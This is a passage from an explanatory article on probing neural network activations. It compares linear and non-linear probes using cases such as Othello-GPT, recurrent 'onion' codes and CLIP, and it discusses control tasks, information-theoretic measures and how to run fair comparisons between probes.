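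### How much of the colour score came from placement?

*How High Is 0.6?*, a re-analysis from October 2026, gives another reason not to read much into the original linear score. The re-analysis predicted the state of each square from a record of who had placed a disc there and when, ignoring flips. This record shows the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, and producing it requires no language model.

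The record alone predicted black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80, while the linear probe on the activations reached 0.74. Adding the activations to the record lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001. The linear probe's colour score is therefore no evidence that the model tracks flips.

For "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe scored 0.81 on the record and 0.99 on the activations. Giving the probe both raised its accuracy by 0.18 over the record alone. This improvement requires information about flips, which the model must have computed from the moves.

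The same study shows that the choice of label affects how much data a probe needs. With about 4,700 training positions per square, the neural-network probe for colour was 89% accurate, compared with 98.7% when trained on far more data. A linear probe for ownership reached 99% with the same 4,700 positions. Someone with a small dataset might have concluded that the model's representation of the board was incomplete, when most of the shortfall came from the colour probe having to learn an XOR.

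### A feature stored as a distance

Changing the label doesn't remove every gap between probes. A gap remained in the small text classifier described earlier, which BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, released as a puzzle. In one of its hidden layers, logistic regression predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.487, while a neural network reached 0.987. The other seven properties had no such gap.

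One solver of the puzzle first tested the kind of explanation that had worked for Othello. If "country" were a combination of two other properties, the layer might not need to encode it separately. The solver compared the country label with the XOR, AND and OR of each of the 21 pairs of the other seven properties. The best of these 63 combinations matched the label on 51.2% of texts, and none fell far enough below 50% for its negation to be a good match. Random guessing on a sample of 1,500 texts has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so no combination did clearly better than chance.

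The solver then assigned each text to the class with the nearer average activation vector. This was right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Vector length was more informative. Texts that mentioned a country tended to have shorter vectors, and ranking the texts by vector length, shortest first, gave an AUC of 0.79.

This suggested that distance from some centre mattered, but more in some directions than in others. A quadratic probe can represent such a pattern, and one fitted to the eight directions along which the activations varied most reached an AUC of 0.97.

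The matrix A in a quadratic probe can be split into perpendicular axes. Each axis has an eigenvalue, which sets how the squared position along that axis affects the score. Here one eigenvalue was −8.47, more than three times the size of any other. Because it is negative, the score for "country" falls as a text moves away from the centre in either direction along that axis. This axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

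The axis was close to the linear probe's direction for "food", which the solver already had. Their cosine similarity was 0.87, while the axis's similarity with any other property's direction was at most 0.4. The solver therefore squared each text's position along the food direction, and that single number predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

The layer thus stores two properties on one axis. The sign of the position shows whether the text mentions food, and its size shows whether the text mentions a country. In a simplified version, the four kinds of text could lie at these positions:

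| Text mentions | Position on the axis |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3 |
| A country only | −1 |
| Food and a country | +1 |
| Food only | +3 |

A single cut at 0 separates the texts about food from the rest, but separating the texts that mention a country takes two cuts, at −2 and +2. In the actual data the four kinds of text were almost equally common, with 365 to 386 of each. The simplified version has equal numbers of each, so the average position is 0 both for texts that mention a country and for texts that don't. Linear probes can therefore learn nothing from this axis about whether a text mentions a country.

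Even this code could look linear if the label were chosen to suit it. A linear probe could read "food but no country", because that label covers everything above +2. But the classifier had to report food and country separately, and the two properties were unrelated in the data, so "country" is a natural feature to probe for. In Othello, by contrast, the rules make ownership a more natural feature than colour.

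The code is non-linear only in this part of the classifier. Each final output is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and the classifier detects countries with more than 95% accuracy, so "country" must be linearly accessible by that layer. The example comes from a puzzle, so it shows that such codes are possible but not how common they are in language models.

### A sequence stored by size

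Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a more elaborate non-linear code that arose in ordinary training (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation vector at each step. Each network read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat them in order, so the vector had to contain the whole sequence after the last token. Networks with only 64 activations repeated 97% of sequences without a mistake.

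One might expect such a network to reserve a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. The larger networks did this, but the smallest ones used the same direction for a token wherever it appeared and marked its position by size. Roughly, the vector was

h = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

where eⱼ is the direction for the token at position j, and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on become steadily smaller. To repeat the sequence, the network identifies the largest component, outputs that token and subtracts it, which leaves the next token as the largest component. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

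An example with a single activation shows why this is hard for a probe. Let every token be +1 or −1, and let each scale be 0.4 times the one before. The sequence +1, −1, −1 is then stored as

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44

The result is positive, so the first token is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second token is −1. Adding back 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also −1.

Without peeling, a probe needs more cuts to read each later token. The first token takes one cut, at zero, the second takes three, the third seven and the ninth 511. Each hidden unit in a one-layer ReLU probe adds at most one crease to its output, and n creases allow at most n + 1 cuts, so reading the ninth token from this single activation would take at least 510 units.

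Csordás and colleagues compared a linear probe, an ordinary neural-network probe and a probe designed to remove tokens one by one. The table gives each probe's accuracy for networks of different sizes.

| Activations in the network | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Peeling probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

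With 64 activations, the code is strongly non-linear, but the probe gap is only 0.03. A researcher who compared only the first two probes would probably conclude that the vector had lost the sequence. With 128 activations, the networks partly used linear codes for pairs of neighbouring tokens, yet the gap is much larger, at 0.24. The size of a probe gap is therefore a poor measure of how non-linear a code is, although some of the studies described earlier use it that way.

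The small networks could also have learned a more linear code. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without feeding each output back in as the next input, a linear probe reached 0.89. Those networks couldn't peel off tokens in the usual way, because peeling requires access to the token just produced.

Editing the vectors gave further evidence of the onion code. To replace one token with another, the researchers added the difference between the two token directions, scaled for the position. In the networks with 64 activations, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time, but only 21% of the time when the researchers held the parameters that make the scale depend properly on position constant. Replacing a linear subspace for the position never worked in these networks. In the largest networks, however, the scaled edit worked 94% of the time even though linear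 edits always worked there, which shows that an edit can succeed without matching the exact form of the code.

The small networks probably differ from the large ones because they have less space. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction in each of nine positions would take 270 distinguishable directions, while the onion code needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues didn't test language models, but they suggest that these models may also be short of space, because they represent a huge number of features in a much smaller residual stream. The onion code also suits tasks that read items back in order, which language models often don't do.

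### When the probe works from the words

A neural-network probe can also do better because it recovers the label from traces of the input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* reports an example in CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. The researchers trained probes to identify the spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" or "behind", from a single vector that CLIP's text encoder computes for the whole caption. They then replaced the relation word, for instance "on" with "beneath", and measured how often the probe predicted the new relation. Their score is this rate minus the 1 in 16 that guessing would get right.

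At layer 2 of CLIP, the linear probe scored 0.045 on spatial relations and the neural network scored 0.214. The same kind of neural network scored 0.218 when trained on a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in the caption and ignores word order. The gap between the two probes therefore doesn't by itself show that CLIP's early layers store spatial relations non-linearly, because the neural network can score about as well from word counts alone.

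With 242 test captions, these scores correspond to the following numbers of correct answers:

| Probe | Input | Correct out of 242 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | CLIP, layer 2 | 26 |
| Neural network | CLIP, layer 2 | 67 |
| Neural network | Bag of words | 68 |
| Linear | Bag of words | 102 |

The neural network did as well with a bag of words as with CLIP's activations, so its lead over the linear probe at layer 2 isn't evidence that CLIP had computed anything about spatial relations. The linear probe did best on the bag of words, which shows that reading the relation doesn't require a non-linear probe. The vectors in early layers are still close to the vectors for individual words, and the neural network probably picked up traces of the relation word that the linear probe missed.

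Similar scores don't prove that the two neural networks used the same clues, and the comparison used only one split of the data. But the results at later layers fit this explanation. The neural network's lead over the linear probe shrank from 0.169 at layer 2 to 0.066 at layer 4 and 0.041 at layer 8, and was gone by layer 10. If CLIP had been building a non-linear code for spatial relations, the lead should have lasted longer or grown.

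### How to tell the causes apart

Changing the label can test whether it combines a linearly stored feature with something else. Nanda's comparison of odd and even moves suggests a way to do this without knowing the feature in advance. The researcher picks a variable that might reverse the direction encoding the label, such as whose turn it is, and trains a separate linear probe for each of its values. If both probes do well and their weights are nearly opposite, the label is probably the XOR of that variable and a linearly stored feature. A linear probe for that feature should then do about as well on all the data as the neural-network probe did on the original label. Someone who tries many labels will eventually find one that fits by luck, so the final comparison needs data not used in the search.

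Fitting simple shapes can show what kind of curve the neural network found. A quadratic probe can represent both disc colour and "country", but its eigenvalues should differ between them. Suppose the score is the product of a vector's positions along two directions of length 1, and let k be the cosine similarity between these directions. The matrix A then has two eigenvalues that can differ from zero:

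½(k + 1) and ½(k − 1)

If the directions are at right angles, k is 0 and the eigenvalues are +½ and −½. This pair suggests that the label combines two separate features, as disc colour does, so a better label is worth looking for. If the two directions are the same, k is 1 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so only the squared position along one axis matters. The puzzle classifier came close to this pattern, with the sign reversed. Real data will be less tidy, and some codes have no simple shape. A quadratic couldn't read the later tokens in the onion example, because it can cross zero at most twice along a line.

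A second probe, trained on the raw input with the same architecture, settings and training examples, tests whether the activation probe's score depends on anything the network has computed. If the second probe does equally well, as it did on the CLIP captions, the activation probe's score is not evidence that the network processed the input further.

Such a match doesn't rule out a non-linear code, though. A probe trained on the words of a text could easily learn that "France" is a country, yet the puzzle classifier stores "country" non-linearly, as a distance from zero. The comparison also depends on which input the probe is given. A powerful enough probe could work out the whole Othello board from the full list of moves, and would then match any probe of the activations. *How High Is 0.6?* avoided this by giving its comparison model the placements but not the flips, which were the part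 of the calculation in question.

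## Did the neural network find the information or compute it?

A neural-network probe that scores higher than logistic regression may have found the label in the activations or computed it from other information there. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because the probe gives the same right answers in both. Control tasks test how easily a probe memorises labels, and probes on untrained networks show how high a probe can score without a learned representation. Some researchers reject the distinction between finding and computing, and the dispute led to measures of how many bits of information about a label a given kind of probe can extract from the activations.

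### Random labels for whole words

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its activation vector, choosing among 45 tags such as "plural noun". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, matching the frequencies of the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "table" might always be tagged as an adverb. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the random tags and scored it on held-out sentences.

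One word's random tag doesn't help predict another word's tag, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that never appeared in training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
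| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. It has about 1.07 million parameters, 23 times as many as the linear probe, and could have reached much of its 97.3% on the real tags by storing each word's usual tag, so that score is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe can memorise too, since its 71.2% on the random tags is far above guessing among 45 tags.

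Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the network's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. A well-chosen ridge penalty, often called weight decay, also raised selectivity. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 did too, probably because the general rules of tagging take fewer examples to learn than a separate random tag for each word. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the inputs and hidden units at each training step, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity. Stopping training early made little difference on this task.

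The probes also made different mistakes. The network was better at telling nouns from adjectives inside phrases, but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the network computed a label that ELMo may not represent.

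On a harder task, the lead of a network with one hidden layer over a simpler probe depended on the settings. The task was to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. The simpler probe was bilinear, meaning that it multiplied the activations of one word by those of another, and it scored 89.0%, against 92.3% for the network. When Hewitt and Liang chose settings that raised selectivity, the bilinear probe reached 91.0% and the network fell to 90.5%. A network with two hidden layers still led, with 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe misses some information about syntax.

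### What selectivity leaves out

A high score on random labels shows that a probe can memorise, but doesn't show that it did so on the real task. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) tests this more directly by comparing accuracy on words in the probe's training data with accuracy on other words. It probed a translation model for the parts of speech of Czech words. With vectors that ignore context, probes scored 4 points higher on seen words when trained on the full set and up to 24 points higher when trained on 50 sentences. With contextual vectors, the difference was never more than 5 points. It was larger for a 512-unit network than for a linear probe. These differences could overstate memorisation, because unseen words tend to be rare and may be harder for other reasons.

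Control tasks are also hard to apply when each input occurs only once, as in many studies that probe whole prompts. If every prompt gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new prompts, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also uses labels that apply to whole problems. When the language model reasoned at length, the linear probe lost accuracy, and a neural-network probe recovered some of it. The paper suggests that the signal survives in a "nonlinear subspace". A control for this interpretation could give all problems on the same topic one random label, then measure how much better the neural-network probe learns such labels than the linear probe does.

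Testing a probe with random labels also won't show whether it computes its answer with a rule, because the test only measures memorisation. For example, a probe can learn to compute the XOR of two features and do so correctly on inputs it has never seen, without memorising anything. The neural network that read disc colour from Othello-GPT probably did this.

### Probing an untrained network

In another control, the researcher keeps the labels but sets some or all of the studied network's weights to random values, then feeds it the same inputs and trains the same kind of probe on its activations. The layers with random weights have learned nothing, so the probe's score shows how well it can do without a learned representation in those layers.

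Zhang and Bowman used this baseline in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), with an untrained LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Hewitt and Liang recount that probes for parts of speech did almost as well on it as on trained networks, and that the trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had less training data. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and these did best on the untrained network. They concluded that trained networks do well at tagging because they have learned about parts of speech, not because they preserve the neighbouring words better.

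Hewitt and Liang ran a similar test by placing an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Activations | Linear accuracy (%) | Linear selectivity | Network accuracy (%) | Network selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The probe gap is largest, at 0.8 points, for the untrained LSTM. This gap can't come from a learned non-linear code, because the LSTM was never trained. The untrained LSTM would rank above ELMo's second layer if judged by the network probe's accuracy alone, but its low selectivity suggests that probes on it rely more on recognising individual words.

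*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this control into a statistical test by using many randomised networks instead of one. It trained ridge regressions to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and repeated this on 100 copies that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in every later block. At the last layer, the randomised copies still reached an R² of about 0.38, which a researcher without this control might have credited to the model's training. The trained model scored about 25 standard deviations higher, but that figure is large partly because the randomised copies' scores varied little, so it doesn't show that training added a great deal.

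If a probe predicts a label better from a trained network's activations than from an untrained network's, training made the label easier to predict. The trained network may still not store the label itself, as the Othello colour probe illustrates.

### Selectivity in 25 newer models

Li and Subramani applied control tasks to 25 language models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. They compared least squares with a ridge penalty to a network with 64 hidden units. Each probe had to predict a word's lexeme, meaning its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), or its inflection, such as past tense or plural. For the control task, they gave every distinct word form a random class. They then calculated

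selectivity difference = network selectivity − linear selectivity

This difference was negative on average for both properties, though in Turkish it was positive for several model families. Li and Subramani infer that the network's extra capacity tends to capture spurious correlations rather than linguistic structure.

The formula is equivalent to the network's lead in accuracy on the real labels minus its lead on the random ones, so either lead can determine the sign. The table shows this for English at the middle layer of two models. Its accuracies on random labels are calculated as accuracy on the real labels minus selectivity.

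| Model and label | Linear, real | Network, real | Linear, random | Network, random | Selectivity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, inflection | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.492 | 0.563 | −0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B, lexeme | 0.796 | 0.857 | 0.650 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, inflection | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.370 | 0.309 | +0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, lexeme | 0.610 | 0.901 | 0.493 | 0.805 | −0.021 |

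The inflection results for Llama-3-8B follow the same pattern as those for ELMo. The two probes scored almost the same on the real labels, but the network scored clearly higher on the random ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the network scored slightly lower than the linear probe on the real inflection labels and fell further behind on the random ones. This gives the network higher selectivity, but it isn't evidence of a non-linear code.

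For lexemes in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the network led by 29 points on the real labels and 31 on the random ones. The larger lead on random labels doesn't prove that the 29 points are spurious. Predicting a lexeme mostly requires recognising the word, as does the control task, so a probe that recognises words better will do better on both tasks. The overlap is extreme in Chinese, where words hardly change form, so random classes for word forms are little more than new names for the lexemes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in Chinese, the linear probe's selectivity for lexemes was between −0.003 and 0 at the five depths in the results, while its accuracy was between 0.67 and 0.91.

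Li and Subramani also warn against reading too much into the contrast between inflection, which had high selectivity, and lexemes, which had almost none. There are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from, and many of the errors involve rare words, so the difficulty of the lexeme task could explain part of the contrast.

### The case for using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the probe that predicts best, however complicated it is. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

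I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, which is 1 bit for two equally common labels. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who makes perfect use of the activations.

No one knows the true probabilities, so researchers have to estimate H(T | R) from a probe's cross-entropy. On average over new data, this is

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL

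KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the labels using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy can't exceed the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate. Weakening a probe to make it more selective usually makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the information, because a probe can learn to predict a label from activations only if they are informative about it.

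They also prove that a language model's activations hold exactly as much information about a label as the original sentence. The proof assumes that no two sentences produce identical vectors, which is almost certain when activations can be any real numbers. Some function then recovers the sentence from its vectors. Processing can't add information, so

I(T; sentence) ≥ I(T; activations) ≥ I(T; recovered sentence) = I(T; sentence)

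and all of these quantities are equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about the language, such as how well a sentence determines its parts of speech, and would reveal nothing about the model. The same proof covers an untrained network, provided that it also gives every sentence different vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks as well. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. This removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult, so the ideal solution is a look-up table. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, since anyone who knows a language has memorised its words. As for the network's mistakes with names like "Environmental Systems Co.", they reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall and so is less likely to mislead.

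They tested their approach on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 networks for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, which fell to 0.23 given BERT's activations and 0.39 given fastText's vectors. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimates were 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, which would mean BERT held less information. Their theory rules this out, because BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. They attribute the result to limited training data, and they acknowledge that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

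### What this leaves of the comparison

When two probes use the same activations, H(T | R) is the same for both and cancels when one cross-entropy is subtracted from the other:

logistic cross-entropy − network cross-entropy = logistic KL − network KL

The difference between the probes therefore measures how much further the logistic probe's probabilities are from the true ones, not how much information the activations hold. Comparing probes is still useful despite the mutual-information argument, because logistic regression can work much better on one network's activations than on another's even when both hold the same information. But the argument does weaken the inference that information is missing when every probe fails, since a more powerful probe might recover it.

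Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between finding information and learning the task. They write the same equation as

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the activations are informative, which makes I(T; R) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes KL small. This distinction matters when a researcher compares layers or models. It is less helpful for comparing two probes on one layer, because I(T; R) is then the same for both, and estimating it accurately also requires a small KL.

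Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with the measure that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which replaces the activations with a baseline instead of the labels with random ones. They show that the two measures have nearly the same estimation error and conclude that the measures agree closely. Yet across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, the rank correlation between the measures was only 0.09 to 0.16 (1 would mean identical rankings). Zhu and Rudzicz point out that switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within either measure gives correlations just as low. Even so, researchers using different measures could easily choose different probes.

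### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of intercepted messages in code. An enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. For anyone who can't break the code, they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors. If f(y | x) is the probability that a predictor f gives to label y after seeing x, then

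H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in the family V can achieve when it isn't given x. V must include predictors that ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Decrypting a message makes more of its information usable, and *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that computing features from an input can do the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this idea to neural representations. It notes that a highly non-linear code can have high mutual information with a label but little usable information about it.

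Suppose two labels are equally common, and on held-out data logistic regression has a cross-entropy of 0.45 bits per example and a neural network has 0.30. Without the activations, the best possible cross-entropy is 1 bit. The usable information is then about

1 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits for logistic regression

1 − 0.30 = 0.70 bits for the neural network

The network extracts 0.15 bits more per example than logistic regression, which extracts 79% as much as the network. The network's remaining loss of 0.30 bits may be information in the activations that neither probe can extract, or uncertainty that no probe could remove. Most software reports cross-entropy in natural logarithms, where the loss would be 0.31 for logistic regression and 0.21 for the network. Dividing by 0.693 converts these losses to bits.

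The amount of information a probe extracts depends on the starting uncertainty as much as on the loss. If only one example in ten were positive, the best constant guess would already have a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so a probe with a loss of 0.45 bits would have extracted only 0.02 bits.

The linear probability model needs a different measure because cross-entropy is undefined for some of its predictions. Xu and colleagues show that when predictors output normal distributions with a fixed spread and a mean linear in x, usable information equals R² times the variance of the label. R² is therefore the corresponding measure for least squares, but it isn't in bits, so subtracting it from the other two probes' figures would be meaningless.

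Usable information doesn't show whether a neural-network probe found the label in the activations or computed it. For example, the label might be the XOR of two independent features that are each present half the time and stored along separate directions. Logistic regression can then use 0 bits of information about the label, while a small network can use 1 bit because it combines the features itself. Usable information is always reported for a named family of probes, which makes its dependence on the probe explicit.

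Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error, and this limit typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The limit is looser for more flexible families of probes, so with the same data, an estimate for a network is usually less certain than one for logistic regression. Estimates can also be negative, even though the true value can't be, because a badly overfitted probe can have a higher cross-entropy than a constant guess.

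### Description length

Usable information depends on the best predictor in a family, regardless of how much data it takes to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that effort in the score. They imagine Alice, who has the activations and the labels, sending the labels in as few bits as possible to Bob, who has only the activations. A good probe shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe to decode it, so the score also includes the bits needed to convey the probe.

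One solution, called the online code, avoids sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob first agree on the type of probe, its starting weights and how to train it. Alice sends a first block of labels without compression, and both of them train the probe on that block. She uses the trained probe to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels, the total length is

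(size of first block) × log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p(label) over the later blocks

where p always comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A probe that learns quickly gives a shorter code.

For example, the two probes from the last calculation might have these losses as their training data grow:

| Labels sent | Labels already used for training | Logistic, bits per label | Network, bits per label |
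|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Next 400 | 400 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Total for 800 labels | | 490 bits | 540 bits |

Logistic regression gives the shorter code, although the network predicts better by the end. If Alice sent another 800 labels at the final rates, the totals would be 850 bits for logistic regression and 780 for the network. Which probe gives the shorter code therefore depends on the size of the dataset.

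Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the weights. The probe keeps a range of plausible values for each weight, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits to send. Training minimises the total bits for the weights and the labels, and removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

They tested both codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's tags and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives results for the online code, in thousands of bits.

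| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags, which depend only on the word, than on real tags, which can change with the sentence. Yet the code for the random tags was much longer, because the probe needed more data to learn them. With the variational code, training cut the two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags and to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on the word vectors was no higher for real tags than for random ones in eight, but description length was shorter for real tags in all ten.

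Description length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more sharply than accuracy did. In a second experiment on parts of speech, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones. Accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew by 53%, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

### Information from a limited amount of data

Two of the researchers behind the mutual-information argument later revised it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, note that the argument assumes that a probe can match the true probabilities, which is unrealistic when training data are limited. Description length depends on the amount of data, but it keeps growing as researchers add examples. They propose a measure that settles at a fixed value. For each training size N, it is

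information at N = loss without the activations − loss with the activations

where the loss is the cross-entropy on new data of a predictor trained on the same N examples. In their theory, each predictor starts from a prior over its possible weights and updates it on the data. In practice, they train an ordinary probe with a ridge penalty, which plays the role of the prior.

If the loss without the activations stays at about 1 bit, the probes in the online-code example give these values:

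| Training examples | Logistic regression (bits) | Neural network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

With 100 examples, the network's predictions from the activations are worse than a constant guess. As N grows, the measure approaches the usable information for each family under suitable conditions, and it approaches the mutual information if the family contains the true probabilities.

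Pimentel and Cotterell drew such curves for parts of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 training sizes from one example to a full dataset. On grammatical relations with little data, the high-dimensional activations of BERT and similar models gave negative values because the probes overfitted, while fastText's vectors gave positive ones. On parts of speech, random word vectors gave much lower values than fastText at first, but the gap slowly narrowed as the data grew, most clearly in English. A probe can eventually learn a word's usual tag from either kind of vector, because both identify the word, but it needs far more examples with random vectors because similar words don't have similar vectors.

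## How should the comparison be run so that a difference can be trusted?

A difference between probes can be trusted if it is larger than chance would produce and the probes were given the same examples, tuned equally carefully, and compared on a test set that was not used to make any choices. The steps below are in the order a researcher would take them, from splitting the data to testing the finished probes on data from another source.

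### Split the data by group

Each group of related examples should go entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Suppose a dataset has one true and one false statement about each of many cities, and a researcher puts a random 80% of the statements in the training set. For 80% of the test statements, the other statement about the same city is in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that learned only which label went with each city would get all of these wrong. It would guess on the remaining 20%, so its accuracy would be about 10%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

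Something similar probably happened in the earlier experiment on statements about cities, where some probes on the copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights scored below 50%. True and false statements about each country were roughly equally common overall, so if most of the training statements that mentioned India happened to be true, most of the test statements that mentioned it had to be false.

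When related examples share a label, splitting them between the training and test sets raises the test score. This will tend to help the neural network most, because a larger probe can memorise more, so the split alone can create a gap between the probes' scores.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* shows the effect of such a leak. The researchers trained logistic probes to tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions in textbook style, then tested them on exam questions rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual posts. The average AUC was 0.042 higher when the test included rewritten versions of the training questions than when all the questions were new to the probes.

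The right group to hold out depends on the claim. To show that a probe works for new cities, a researcher has to keep every example from the test cities out of the training data, and the same applies to patients. The validation data have to be separated in the same way, or the researcher will end up choosing settings that help the probe memorise cities or patients.

### Standardise the activations and tune every probe

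Standardising means subtracting each activation's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data alone. Without it, a ridge penalty favours large activations. An activation on a scale 100 times smaller needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect, which makes its penalty 10,000 times higher. Networks also train slowly when their inputs have very different scales. Standardising can hurt by enlarging activations that hold mostly noise. Whether or not the activations are standardised, all the probes should receive the same version.

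Each probe then needs its own search for good settings, with a similar number of attempts and the same validation data. The same penalty restrains a network and a logistic regression to different degrees, so sharing one doesn't treat them equally. *How High Is 0.6?* tries 21 penalty strengths for its linear decoder, from 0.000001 to 10,000. It compares the best one with a neural network and two kinds of decision-tree model on a separate selection set, and scores only the chosen decoder on the test data.

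Many comparisons treat the probes less evenly. In the medical study, the neural network's AUC was on average 0.037 higher than logistic regression's, but the network used early stopping while logistic regression used one fixed penalty. Gao and colleagues gained 3.5 points of accuracy just by tuning that penalty, so uneven tuning could plausibly explain a lead of this size.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* mostly used default settings. Its largest neural-network probes had 16.8 million parameters and were trained on about 4,800 essays, and on two of the seven language models logistic regression often stopped before it had converged. A difference between those probes could come from the optimiser as easily as from the geometry of the activations.

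### Choose the layer on validation data

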